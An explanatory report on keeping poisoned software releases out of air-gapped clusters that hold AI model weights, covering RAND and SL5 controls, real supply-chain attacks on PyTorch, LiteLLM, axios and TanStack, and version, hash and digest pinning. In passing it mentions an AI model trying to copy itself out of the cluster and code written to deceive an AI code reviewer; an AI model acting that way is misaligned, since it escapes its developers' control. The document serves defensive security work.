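# Controlling vendor updates into high-security AI clusters: pinning, staging and offline mirrors

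## How software updates enter an AI cluster that holds model weights

Update control means deciding which new releases of outside software may run on a protected group of computers, and when. For an AI developer, the most important of these computers are those that hold model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Program code combines these numbers with an input to produce an output, but nearly all of the model's ability lies in the numbers, so anyone who copies them has the model.

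A stolen copy of the weights is worth a great deal. In its report on securing weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief avoids the cost of training and escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits. States have a further motive. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point to models that can automate AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. A government might want such a model, or want to keep a rival from having one. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

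To defend against such an attacker, developers can isolate the weight-holding cluster, the group of computers that store or use the weights in readable form. The strictest designs put an air gap around it, meaning that no network connection links it to any outside network. An air gap keeps a remote attacker from logging in directly, but it does not protect against flaws or malicious code in software that the developer brings in on purpose. Few AI developers write their own operating system, and an accelerator (the specialised chip, usually a graphics processor, that does the arithmetic for training) needs driver software from its maker. According to RAND, third-party code makes up a very significant part of most organisations' code, and often the majority. Developers also have to keep bringing in new software, because new hardware needs new drivers, researchers want current tools, and people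 keep finding flaws in what is already installed.

Any of these deliveries could be a poisoned release, which is a version of real software that is published through its normal channel but contains malicious code added by an attacker.

### What arrives, and what it can do once inside

| Software | Typical publisher | Privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Linux distributors such as Red Hat and Canonical | Its core, the kernel, controls every program, file and region of memory on the machine |
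| Container images (a program packed together with the files it needs) | Chip makers, software firms and volunteers | The rights of the container, often administrator rights inside it, plus any accelerators the operator attaches |
| Python packages | Companies and volunteers | All the rights of the program that loads them |
| Accelerator drivers | Chip makers such as NVIDIA and AMD | Partly inside the kernel, with the kernel's control of the machine |
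| Firmware (software stored in the hardware itself) | Makers of chips, network cards and servers | Beneath the operating system; it can survive a complete reinstallation |
| Security agents (programs that watch for intrusions) | Security vendors | Usually administrator or kernel rights, because they must observe other programs |

A Python package has no special privileges of its own, but when it is loaded into a training program, it can read the model weights because the program has to read them. An attacker who only wants to copy the weights may therefore not need to compromise the kernel. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) lists compromised Python packages among the dangers, along with the precompiled files that let AI frameworks run on accelerators.

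Thiergart and colleagues single out firmware because it implements all the other security mechanisms of an accelerator. Someone who can change the firmware can switch off the barriers between the chip's memory and the host computer, as well as the encryption of data entering and leaving the chip.

Most of these programs have dependencies, which are software written by others that a program needs in order to build or run. A dependency of a dependency is called a transitive dependency. An engineer who asks for one package may therefore install dozens, from publishers the engineer has never heard of. RAND thought that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review for this reason, and that securing them or building an in-house replacement would take a very significant effort.

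### The path of one update

Suppose that a training program uses a numerical library, and that the library's maintainers are about to publish a new version.

The maintainers first change the source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a shared online repository. An attacker can get in at this stage with a maintainer's stolen password, or by contributing useful work until the other maintainers grant them publishing rights. The customer's main defence is to read the changes before accepting the new version.

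Next, an automated build service, often rented by the maintainers, turns the source into the files that users install. For much numerical software, these files contain machine code that people cannot easily read. Whoever controls the build service can add instructions that appear nowhere in the source, so reviewing the source will not reveal them. One control is a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source code and which build service produced a file. The other is an independent rebuild, in which the customer compiles the published source and either compares the result with the publisher's file or installs its own build instead.

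The publisher then signs the file. Signing starts with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value called a digest. Changing one character of the file changes the digest, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same digest. The publisher combines the digest with a secret key to make a digital signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. This check detects any change made to the file after signing, so an attacker has to steal the secret key or get a malicious file into the queue before signing.

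From there the file goes to a registry, a public service for downloading packages or container images, such as PyPI for Python or Docker Hub for containers. Drivers and firmware more often come from the vendor's own server. An attacker with stolen publishing credentials can skip the earlier steps and upload a new version directly. Customers can protect themselves with a pin, a rule that accepts only one named version or, more strictly, only one exact file, identified by its digest. They can also impose a waiting period, a minimum age that a version must reach before they install it, in the hope that somebody else discovers the attack first.

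An isolated cluster cannot reach the registry, so staff download the release outside, check it and carry it across the air gap to an offline mirror, an internal copy that the cluster's machines install from instead. Later changes at the registry do not affect the mirror. However, an intruder who can write to the mirror can tamper with the software on every machine that installs from it. To limit this risk, developers restrict who may add files, require two people to approve each addition and check digests again on arrival.

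Engineers next install the release on test machines, preferably ones without real weights, and watch for crashes, unexpected file access or attempts to open connections. Malicious code can evade this test by staying idle until a certain date, or until it detects a machine that looks like the real cluster. Engineers can keep watching for the same signs in the cluster itself by using a staged rollout, in which the update goes to a few machines first and to the rest only after a period without trouble. If malicious code is still undetected by then, the remaining defences are limits on what it can read and send.

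### What a valid signature leaves unproved

Which checks still work depends on where an attacker enters this path. A file altered on the registry's server has the wrong digest, and a customer who checks the digest will reject it. If the malicious code was already in the source or came from the build service, the publisher signs it along with everything else, so the digest is correct, the signature is valid, and the file has the expected name and location.

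A signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but not what the file does. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, explains that hashes and signatures can verify that downloaded training data and AI models match their source, but cannot reveal changes made before publication. The same reasoning applies to any file. Attackers can also steal signing keys, and RAND cites hundreds of malicious programs signed with keys stolen from Microsoft. RAND also considers a vendor that cooperates with a government, under a law or a secret agreement, in which case the signature would be genuine.

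Provenance attestations partly close the gap. RAND's higher security levels require software that meets Level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for trustworthy builds. RAND cautions that SLSA gives partial assurance about how a build took place, and none against source code tampering or a malicious provider. It adds that SLSA does not cover dependencies, so a compliant program can depend on non-compliant ones, and the customer has to verify the whole dependency tree separately.

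### RAND's five security levels

The levels, SL1 to SL5, rank systems by how capable an attacker they can withstand. RAND developed them after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | What RAND adds on outside software |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Moderately frequent updates; a look at the software's reputation before use |
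| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Frequent updates; review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Critical security updates on production systems within seven days; an inventory of all installed software |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Only approved applications may run, after a thorough security review; SLSA Level 3 for all software |
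| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | All software built internally, or developed or recommended by an extremely reliable source |

RAND offers the levels as a means of calibration rather than a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

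The strictest update controls belong mostly to a target design, and the SL5 standard is the most detailed public account of that design. Current practice is well short of it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3.

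### The SL5 standard and its weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and came out as a paper in May. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls. They quote NIST's text for each control and add what SL5 requires beyond it.

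The design has two layers. An air-gapped SL5 Network supports the developer's research, training and internal use of models, and may link several sites through encrypted lines. The Weight Enclaves are smaller isolated zones inside it for work that needs direct access to the weights. Each enclave stays within one building and contains as little software as possible. Researchers can run experimental code in confined environments on the wider network, but they may not even open an interactive coding session within an enclave.

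Several of the controls decide what happens to an update.

- Enclaves run nothing by default. Under NIST's control CM-7(5), the developer keeps a list of authorised programs, which it can narrow to specific versions, and the machines refuse everything else. The overlay adds testing suited to a state attacker, and a signature, before any program enters.
- Accelerators in an enclave must check a signature on all code before running it (SI-7(15)), down to the small routines that carry out single mathematical operations.
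- Accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed (SI-7(10)), even from someone with full control of the host computer.
- The developer must assess a system before selecting, accepting, modifying or updating it (SR-5(2)). NIST suggests looking for malicious code and backdoors by such means as code analysis and penetration testing.
- External data waits in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening (AC-4). Thiergart and colleagues count code and configuration files among the data to screen, including code written to deceive an AI system that reviews code.

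Unlike a vendor's signature, the one in the first of these controls comes after the developer's own testing, so it records that someone on the customer's side examined the program. The hardware has no equivalent safeguard for firmware. A developer can decline to install a firmware release, but the chip will accept any release its manufacturer has signed, including one poisoned before signing.

The outbound bandwidth limit (SC-7(10)) is designed on the assumption that some of these controls will fail. Hardware at the enclave's edge caps the amount of data that can leave, so that even malicious code with full access to the weights cannot send them out in a useful time. Thiergart and colleagues leave the number to each developer. RAND's example for SL4 is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, at which rate a complete copy takes 20 years. Because a thief might settle for a compressed or partial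 copy, RAND advises planning as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size, which would reduce the time to at most two years. The cap protects weights only because they are so large. Encryption keys or a description of the model's architecture could be sent out easily, and a poisoned driver that sabotages training needs no outbound connection.

The first version contains little on how to handle updates. It sets no deadline for installing security fixes, does not require an offline mirror or independent rebuilds, and lets each developer choose how often to revise the list of authorised programs. Its addition to the control on assessment before updates covers testing sample accelerators before acceptance, but does not specify how deeply to review a new driver or library. One inherited NIST control (SI-3) calls for automatic updates to malware detection as new releases appear,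 subject to the organisation's own policy, but in an air-gapped network each of these updates has to cross the air gap like any other software. The omissions are partly deliberate. Thiergart and colleagues confined this version to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs, and expect most controls from existing government baselines to apply as well. They list the screening of external data as an open question because the best available detection is still inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

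### New attacks and old flaws

A developer has reason to keep updating a working cluster despite the risk of poisoned releases, because old software has flaws too. These flaws become more dangerous once they are public, since attackers can study the published fix to learn what it repairs. RAND counted almost 30,000 reported vulnerabilities of critical severity over a decade. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 21 of high severity in nine years. Attackers can exploit such flaws long after they become public. The SamSam ransomware of 2015 to 2018 relied on some that had been public since 2010 to 2012.

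An air gap makes a known flaw harder to reach, since an attacker must first get inside. But some threats start inside, such as an employee secretly working for someone else, or malicious code from an earlier poisoned release that tries to gain more privileges. Thiergart and colleagues also count the AI model itself as a possible insider, since it might try to copy itself out.

Official advice on updates is conflicting. A separate RAND catalogue of controls for model weights recommends both isolating weight storage and patching systems regularly. It lists supply chain attacks among the threats that patching reduces, although every vendor patch itself arrives through the supply chain. The conflict is sharper in the five levels because they are cumulative. A developer at SL5 must still meet the SL3 deadline of seven days for critical updates to production systems, including firmware, and must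 cut off access for any machine that misses it. It must also review new applications thoroughly and admit only software that is built in-house or comes from an extremely reliable source. If examining an urgent driver fix takes eight days, the developer has to install it unexamined or take the machines out of use.

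## Poisoned releases that reached AI developers

The best-documented poisoned releases in AI development are open-source Python and JavaScript packages rather than drivers or firmware. In most of these cases the attackers wanted credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens for other services, and credentials stolen from one victim often gave them access to the next. Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a misleading name, and does nothing until somebody installs it by mistake. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that in two of the recent attacks, the attackers instead put their code into widely used packages, so customers who routinely fetched the latest version also fetched the malware.

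### Two early cases

PyTorch is one of the most widely used frameworks for training AI models. In 2022 its nightly test builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the public Python package index, until an outsider did in December and uploaded a different package under it. Python's installer, pip, checked both places and installed the public copy. Security engineers call this dependency confusion.

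Anyone who used pip to install PyTorch's nightly build for Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 received the outsider's substitute for one of its dependencies. When a program loaded the substitute, it collected details of the machine, the user's SSH keys (which open connections to other machines) and up to 1,000 small files from the user's home folder. It sent them out in DNS queries, the look-ups that turn a site's name into a network address, which many networks allow even when they block other traffic. Press reports at the time cited more than 2,300 downloads. If users had pinned the dependency to the genuine file's digest, pip would have rejected the substitute. An installer that consulted only PyTorch's own server would not have fetched it. The PyTorch team renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI.

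Two years later, in December 2024, an attacker used the build service to target Ultralytics, whose software recognises objects in images. The attacker proposed a change to the project on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their source code. The name of the attacker's branch (a working copy of the source) contained commands, and an automated workflow pasted that name into a command line and ran it. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook classes this as script injection in GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service.

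From there the attacker added a cryptocurrency miner to version 8.3.41 while the service was assembling it, leaving the source on GitHub clean. The release was available for about twelve hours, until users noticed their processors running at full load. The maintainers' replacement, 8.3.42, also contained the miner because they had not yet found out how the attacker got in. Two days later the attacker published two more versions with a publishing token that the maintainers had failed to revoke. It is unclear how many machines ran the miner. An independent rebuild from the clean source would have exposed the difference, and customers who waited a day before installing new releases would have skipped 8.3.41.

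### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library and server that lets a program talk to more than 100 language models through a common format. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that it is present in 36 percent of cloud environments. Organisations that run the server typically store their access keys for every AI provider on it, which makes the server an attractive target.

The attackers, a criminal group known as TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a scanner for known flaws that LiteLLM's build service ran. According to Akamai (2026), the group had stolen an access token from the Trivy project about three weeks earlier. On 19 March it used the token to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action to malicious code. These tags are mutable, meaning their owner can later point the same label at different contents. Every build service that fetched Trivy by one of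 the redirected tags then ran the attackers' code.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses at LiteLLM. The company had not pinned the Trivy scanner, ran it in the same environment as the rest of the release process, and stored the passwords for publishing releases there as permanent values that any step could read. TeamPCP took the passwords and, on 24 March, uploaded two versions directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code.

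Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the part of LiteLLM that runs the server. Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file. Python runs certain lines in such files whenever it starts, so the code ran alongside every Python program on the machine, even those unrelated to LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the March attack, the code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, credentials for the three big cloud providers and tokens for Kubernetes, the software many organisations use to distribute containers across a cluster's machines. SecuriTricks' *AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Poisoning Alert* (2026), which passes on an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS, reports that if the code found a Kubernetes cluster, it started containers with high privileges and left permanent backdoors.

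Trend Micro (2026) credits the discovery of the attack to crashes caused by a bug in the malware. The malware's .pth file started a new Python process, which ran the .pth file again, and so on until the machine crashed. Without this bug, the attack would have stayed hidden for longer.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The download rates are similar, at roughly 800 and 1,000 a minute, so the counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. PyPI also compared its count with LiteLLM's usual traffic of about 1,700 installations a minute and concluded that 40 to 50 percent of all installations were unpinned and took the newest version.

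Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since one company's automated builds can fetch the same file hundreds of times and some of those machines hold nothing worth stealing. The security firm CloudSEK later estimated the exposure at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* notes that CloudSEK reconstructed these figures and does not offer them as proof that any particular organisation was breached.

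Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies. But customers who get LiteLLM only through another package may not think to pin it. BestHub counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM directly, and 88 percent of them accepted the malicious versions. A waiting period also covers these transitive dependencies, provided the installer applies it to everything it fetches.

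### LiteLLM again in October 2026

After March the company rebuilt its release process. It separated the stages, began replacing permanent passwords with short-lived ones, and signed its container images. Seven months later an attacker used the new process to publish malware.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when an employee mistakenly put a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents into a public GitHub repository. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed the two-factor login check, so the attacker did not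 have to complete one.

Within hours, the attacker also stole the tokens of two engineers responsible for publishing. According to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker ran workflows on throwaway branches to send the tokens out, then deleted the records of those runs minutes later. The next visible step came eleven days later.

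On 21 October the attacker tried to change the release process to fetch its source from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm". The change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. A release normally also needs approval from a special account that works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step.

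The malicious LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC and as a container image six minutes later. An outside researcher reported it at 12:06. PyPI blocked it at 13:23, but the images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry. The official image, which had been the safe choice in March, carried the malware this time. The attacker's release also took over the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", so customers could get a malicious image without requesting version 1.107.0 by name.

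Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found a credential stealer and a backdoor, both of which ran whenever Python started. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, gives a longer list of targets than the one from March. The additions are build service secrets, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the AI providers' keys from LiteLLM's own database. On rented cloud machines, the code also requested the machine's own credentials from the cloud provider.

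Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Wiz had seen the same pattern from criminals who run AI services at their victims' expense. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

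The two LiteLLM attacks call for different defences. PyPI recommends that maintainers publish through a registered build workflow, partly because users can then notice a release that came from anywhere else. That check could have alerted users in March, when the attackers uploaded their files by hand, but LiteLLM adopted the method only afterwards. It would have helped little in October, because LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release, so a provenance attestation would have named the right pipeline. An independent rebuild from the genuine repository would have revealed the difference, as would an inspection of the release by someone who knew which repository it should come from. For most customers, the easier protections were to pin an exact version, using a digest instead of a tag for the container image, and to wait a day before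 installing a new release.

### What OpenAI and a contractor have disclosed

OpenAI has published two statements about poisoned packages in its own systems. The first concerns axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. On 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, an attacker used the maintainer's hijacked account on npm, the main JavaScript registry, to publish axios versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Both versions added a dependency that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

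OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) confirms that an automated workflow used in signing the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that marks ChatGPT and other OpenAI applications as genuine. An attacker with that certificate could have signed malware to make it look like OpenAI's software. OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the workflow's steps ran. It replaced the certificate anyway and required Mac users to update their applications by 8 May.

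OpenAI says the root cause was a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referred to one of its components by a "floating tag", which can be moved to a different version, instead of by the fixed identifier of one exact version. It also had no minimumReleaseAge, the setting that imposes a waiting period on new packages. The missing waiting period probably mattered more, because a component pinned to an exact version may still fetch new packages each time it runs. The workflow ran the malicious axios on the day of the attack, so a one-day waiting period would have blocked it.

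Provenance checks would have offered weak protection in this case too. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland argues that even if axios had tied its releases to a verified GitHub workflow, the malicious version would still have appeared under the real maintainer's identity, because the attacker was acting as the maintainer.

OpenAI then began to introduce waiting periods and other controls across the company, but the next attack came before it had finished. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that on 11 May TeamPCP published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*, the attackers had taken over TanStack's build machine mid-build, and the project's legitimate release process published the files. The same campaign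 hit more than 170 packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), one of them was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the package that Python programs use to access the French developer Mistral AI's models. Mistral's customers were therefore among the potential victims.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the malware reached two employees' devices. The attackers then got into a limited number of internal source code repositories the employees could open, and took what OpenAI describes as limited credential material. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's applications, which the company had to replace for the second time in two months. OpenAI had identified the right control in April, but when the credentials were stolen in May, it did not yet cover every machine that installs packages. Neither of the two devices had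 received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

In both statements, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or intellectual property. In April it also said it had no evidence that they had reached its systems, but in May it said this only of its production systems. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm each time, which makes the findings somewhat more credible, but they are still the company's own account.

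Contractors can be exposed in the same way. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data, and Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. The company confirmed a security incident tied to the March attack on LiteLLM. In a statement cited in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, it said it was one of thousands of affected firms. Online reports said the attackers also obtained customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects, but Fortune described these reports as unconfirmed.

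### From a build service to the cluster

None of these accounts reports a theft of model weights. They do confirm that poisoned packages reached employees' devices, a signing workflow and source code repositories at OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI developers. The lack of a reported theft is weak evidence about what such access makes possible, because most of the attackers seem to have wanted something else. Jensen and Wang found that the October intruder, while inside LiteLLM's systems, mainly looked for tokens to use AI models. A state that wanted weights would have more reason to avoid detection than criminals who want free computing or quick money, so its operations would be less likely to appear in a public incident report.

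A build service is a useful starting point for such an attacker because it connects outside code with internal systems. It downloads packages from public registries, builds them and the developer's own code into container images, and uses credentials to deliver the images to the machines that will run them. A poisoned package that runs during a build step can read any credentials that step can access, as Trivy did at LiteLLM.

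If one of these credentials is a Kubernetes token with broad rights on the cluster that holds the weights, the attacker can use it to start a container with administrator rights on each machine. The container can then read that machine's disks and memory, including any weights that a training program has loaded. This does not require a skilled human operator. McCarty and Aguirre, in *PyPI package with 3.6m daily downloads is compromised*, found that the March version of the LiteLLM malware could take over entire Kubernetes clusters.

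In a rented cloud, an attacker may not need to enter the training machines to steal the weights. Cloud providers give each machine a role, which is a set of permissions it can use without a password. Programs on the machine get temporary credentials for that role from a local service, and the October malware requested these credentials. If a build machine's role allows it to read the storage where the developer keeps its weights, the attacker can use the stolen credentials to copy them. The usual remedy is to give build machines a role that cannot read weights.

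An air gap blocks both of these routes, since stolen credentials are useless without a connection to the cluster, but it does not block what the build service itself produces. An attacker who controls the service can add a few instructions to the next training image, just as LiteLLM's pipeline built malware for LiteLLM's customers. The service then signs the image, staff carry it across the gap, and the cluster accepts it because the signature is the developer's own. The draft SL5 standard calls for testing and a signature before any program enters a weight enclave, but an attacker who controls the build service can supply that signature if the service can sign by itself.

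Developers can make this harder by preparing cluster software on a separate build service with no connection to public registries, and by keeping the signing key on a device that requires a person to be present. LiteLLM's original rule for approving releases came close to this second measure, and the stolen tokens alone would not have satisfied it. But Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule. Anyone who can change the approval rules therefore needs at least as much protection as those who approve releases.

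## Pinning versions, hashes and digests

In both LiteLLM attacks, customers who had pinned an earlier version did not receive the malicious one. Whether a project gets that protection depends on the instructions its developers give the package manager, the program that selects, downloads and installs packages.

### How a package manager chooses a version

Most developers specify a range of versions. When a developer adds a JavaScript package, npm by default records a range such as ^8.3.5, which accepts any version from 8.3.5 up to but not including 9.0.0. The range relies on semantic versioning, a convention in which publishers raise the first number for changes that may break other programs, the second for new features and the third for bug fixes. A project with this range gets bug fixes automatically, but it would also get a malicious version that an attacker published as 8.3.6.

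Each installed package has its own dependencies, usually also specified as version ranges, and the package manager resolves them all into a complete set. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) found a median of 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones in a sample of popular JavaScript projects on GitHub. The developers of such a project set the version rules for 11 packages, and other people set them for the rest. Because npm generally takes the newest version that a range allows, the same list of requirements can produce different software from one day to the next.

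A lock file prevents this. The package manager records the exact version of every package in the tree, usually with a hash of each file, and later installations follow that record. Developers have to use "npm ci", which stops if the lock file and the list of requirements disagree, because "npm install" may rewrite the lock file to match. The lock file also protects only its own project, because npm ignores a library's lock file when somebody else installs the library.

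### From a version range to a digest

| Rule | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Range | flask>=3.0 | The version, whenever the publisher releases a new one |
| Exact version | flask==3.0.0 | The file supplied under that version, and Flask's own dependencies |
| Exact version with file hash | flask==3.0.0 --hash=sha256:… | Nothing in the file |
| Container digest | python@sha256:5be4… | Nothing in the image |
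| Source commit hash | some-tool@b07c7f8… | Nothing in the source, but possibly what it downloads when it runs |

*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) gives a loose and a stricter recipe for the same small container image. The loose recipe starts from the public image python:3.11-slim and installs Flask, a package for building web services, without naming a version. The stricter one starts from python:3.11@sha256:5be4… (digest shortened from 64 characters) and installs flask==3.0.0.

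Suppose an attacker steals the accounts of both publishers. "3.11-slim" is a mutable tag, so the attacker can point it at a malicious image. The attacker also publishes a malicious Flask 3.9.9. The next build from the loose recipe includes both, although nobody has edited the recipe. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) describes a real case from April 2026, in which poisoned tags on the public image of KICS, a security scanner, stayed up for about half an hour.

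The stricter recipe still gets the original Python image. A container digest is the hash of a manifest, a small file that lists the digests of the image's parts. The customer's software recalculates these digests after downloading and rejects any image that doesn't match. The "3.11" before the digest is only a note for human readers.

The Flask line offers less protection. It excludes the malicious 3.9.9, but Flask 3.0.0 accepts any version of its dependency Werkzeug from 3.0.0 upwards, so an attacker who controls Werkzeug can still get malicious code installed. A single version of a package may also include several files for different kinds of machine, and the publisher may be able to add more later. Developers can prevent both problems by adding a hash. If any requirement has a hash, pip requires an exact version and a hash for every package it installs, including Werkzeug, and stops if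 either is missing or doesn't match.

Build services often fetch tools directly from a source repository, using either a tag such as "v4", which can be moved to different code, or a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the source. On 14 March 2025 an attacker moved the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a tool for GitHub's build service, to a single malicious commit that wrote passwords and keys into build logs. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists every tag from v1 to v45.0.7 as affected, and Fluid Attacks puts the number of affected repositories at more than 23,000. Projects that had pinned an earlier commit hash kept running the old code.

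A waiting period based on a version's age would not have stopped this attack, which replaced the contents of old versions. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, examined a copy of the repository in which the attack moved 346 tags. At least 340 of them had been stable for 148 days or more.

Customers cannot treat every moved tag as a sign of attack, because many moves are probably harmless. Some of GitHub's guidance has encouraged maintainers to move a tag like "v4" to each new release in the 4 series. Rapaport and colleagues compared successive archived states of public repositories from 2016 to 2025 and found 626,008 moved tags, 68 percent of which pointed to different file contents afterwards. The true number of moved tags is higher, because the archive misses changes between its visits.

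### What a hash guarantees

A hash pin guarantees that a file has not changed by a single byte since someone pinned it, but not that the file was safe to begin with. A developer who generated a lock file while LiteLLM 1.82.8 was on PyPI would have recorded the hash of the malware. PyPI has since blocked that file, but an internal mirror that had already copied it would keep serving it, and every hash check would pass.

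A commit hash does not prove that the code came from the repository named beside it. GitHub stores a repository together with its forks, the copies that other people make to work on, so a build file can name the official repository and a commit that exists only in an attacker's fork. Whoever approves a new pin has to check that the commit belongs to the official project.

A second weakness of commit hashes is that most Git repositories still use SHA-1, an old hash function. Since 2017, researchers have been able to create two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. Git detects the known methods, and an attacker would have to prepare both the harmless and the malicious version before anyone made the pin. The risk is remote for most companies. To protect against the state attackers that the SL5 standard addresses, a developer can, with little effort, add a SHA-256 digest of the downloaded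 source.

When the pinned content is no longer available, a correctly configured build stops. Rapaport and colleagues saw this in Nixpkgs, a large software collection that records a hash for each source it downloads. With the collection's stored copies switched off, seven packages failed to build, four because the source's tag had disappeared and three because the tag's contents no longer matched the recorded hash. A failed build is safer than a silent substitution, but it can hold up work until somebody finds the original file.

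### What a pin does not cover

Developers often pin the packages their program uses but forget to pin the tools that build it. Solarin reproduces the build recipe of llama-cpp-python, a package for running language models from Python. The recipe starts from an NVIDIA image named by tag, upgrades the operating system's packages to their newest versions, and then installs the newest versions of pip and cmake, which directs the compilation. Someone could pin the source of llama-cpp-python to an exact commit and still compile it with a poisoned tool released that morning. Schneider warns about such one-off installations in container recipes because they bypass the project's lock file.

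Some packages run a script during installation. In June 2026, according to Schneider, attackers put malware into such scripts in at least 32 releases of Red Hat's JavaScript packages, so it ran before any application code. A hash pin on an earlier release would have kept these out. However, a harmless, correctly pinned script may download another file from a web address. The pin does not cover that file, so whoever controls the address can replace it later. Another recipe that Solarin reproduces, for the document assistant DocsGPT, downloads a script from the web and runs it immediately without checking its contents. Developers can tell npm to ignore installation scripts, though some packages will not work without them.

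Programs can also fetch files at run time. Hugging Face's transformers library downloads a model by name when a program first loads it and, if the user permits, runs Python code stored with the model. Unless the program specifies a commit, the library downloads the newest revision. Inside an air-gapped cluster the download fails, so staff have to bring in the model and its code and record digests for both.

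*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) measures how much software changes because of these gaps. It takes container recipes that public projects used in 2023 and compares 1,096 of the original images with rebuilds made less than two years later. In half of the cases, at least 22.6 percent of the packages had changed version, and only 70 images kept the same version of every package. Recipes that followed the usual advice on pinning did little better. One likely reason is that the automated check for this advice covers only packages named in the recipe, while their dependencies continue to change.

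Even a complete set of pins gives little protection if a program replaces them without review. Datadog, a monitoring company, explains that Dependabot, GitHub's update service, can regularly propose changing each pinned hash to that of the latest version. This saves engineers tedious work, but a project that accepts the proposals automatically follows the newest release almost as closely as it would with a version range. The hash then fixes the contents only between one proposal and the next.

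### Can pinning increase exposure?

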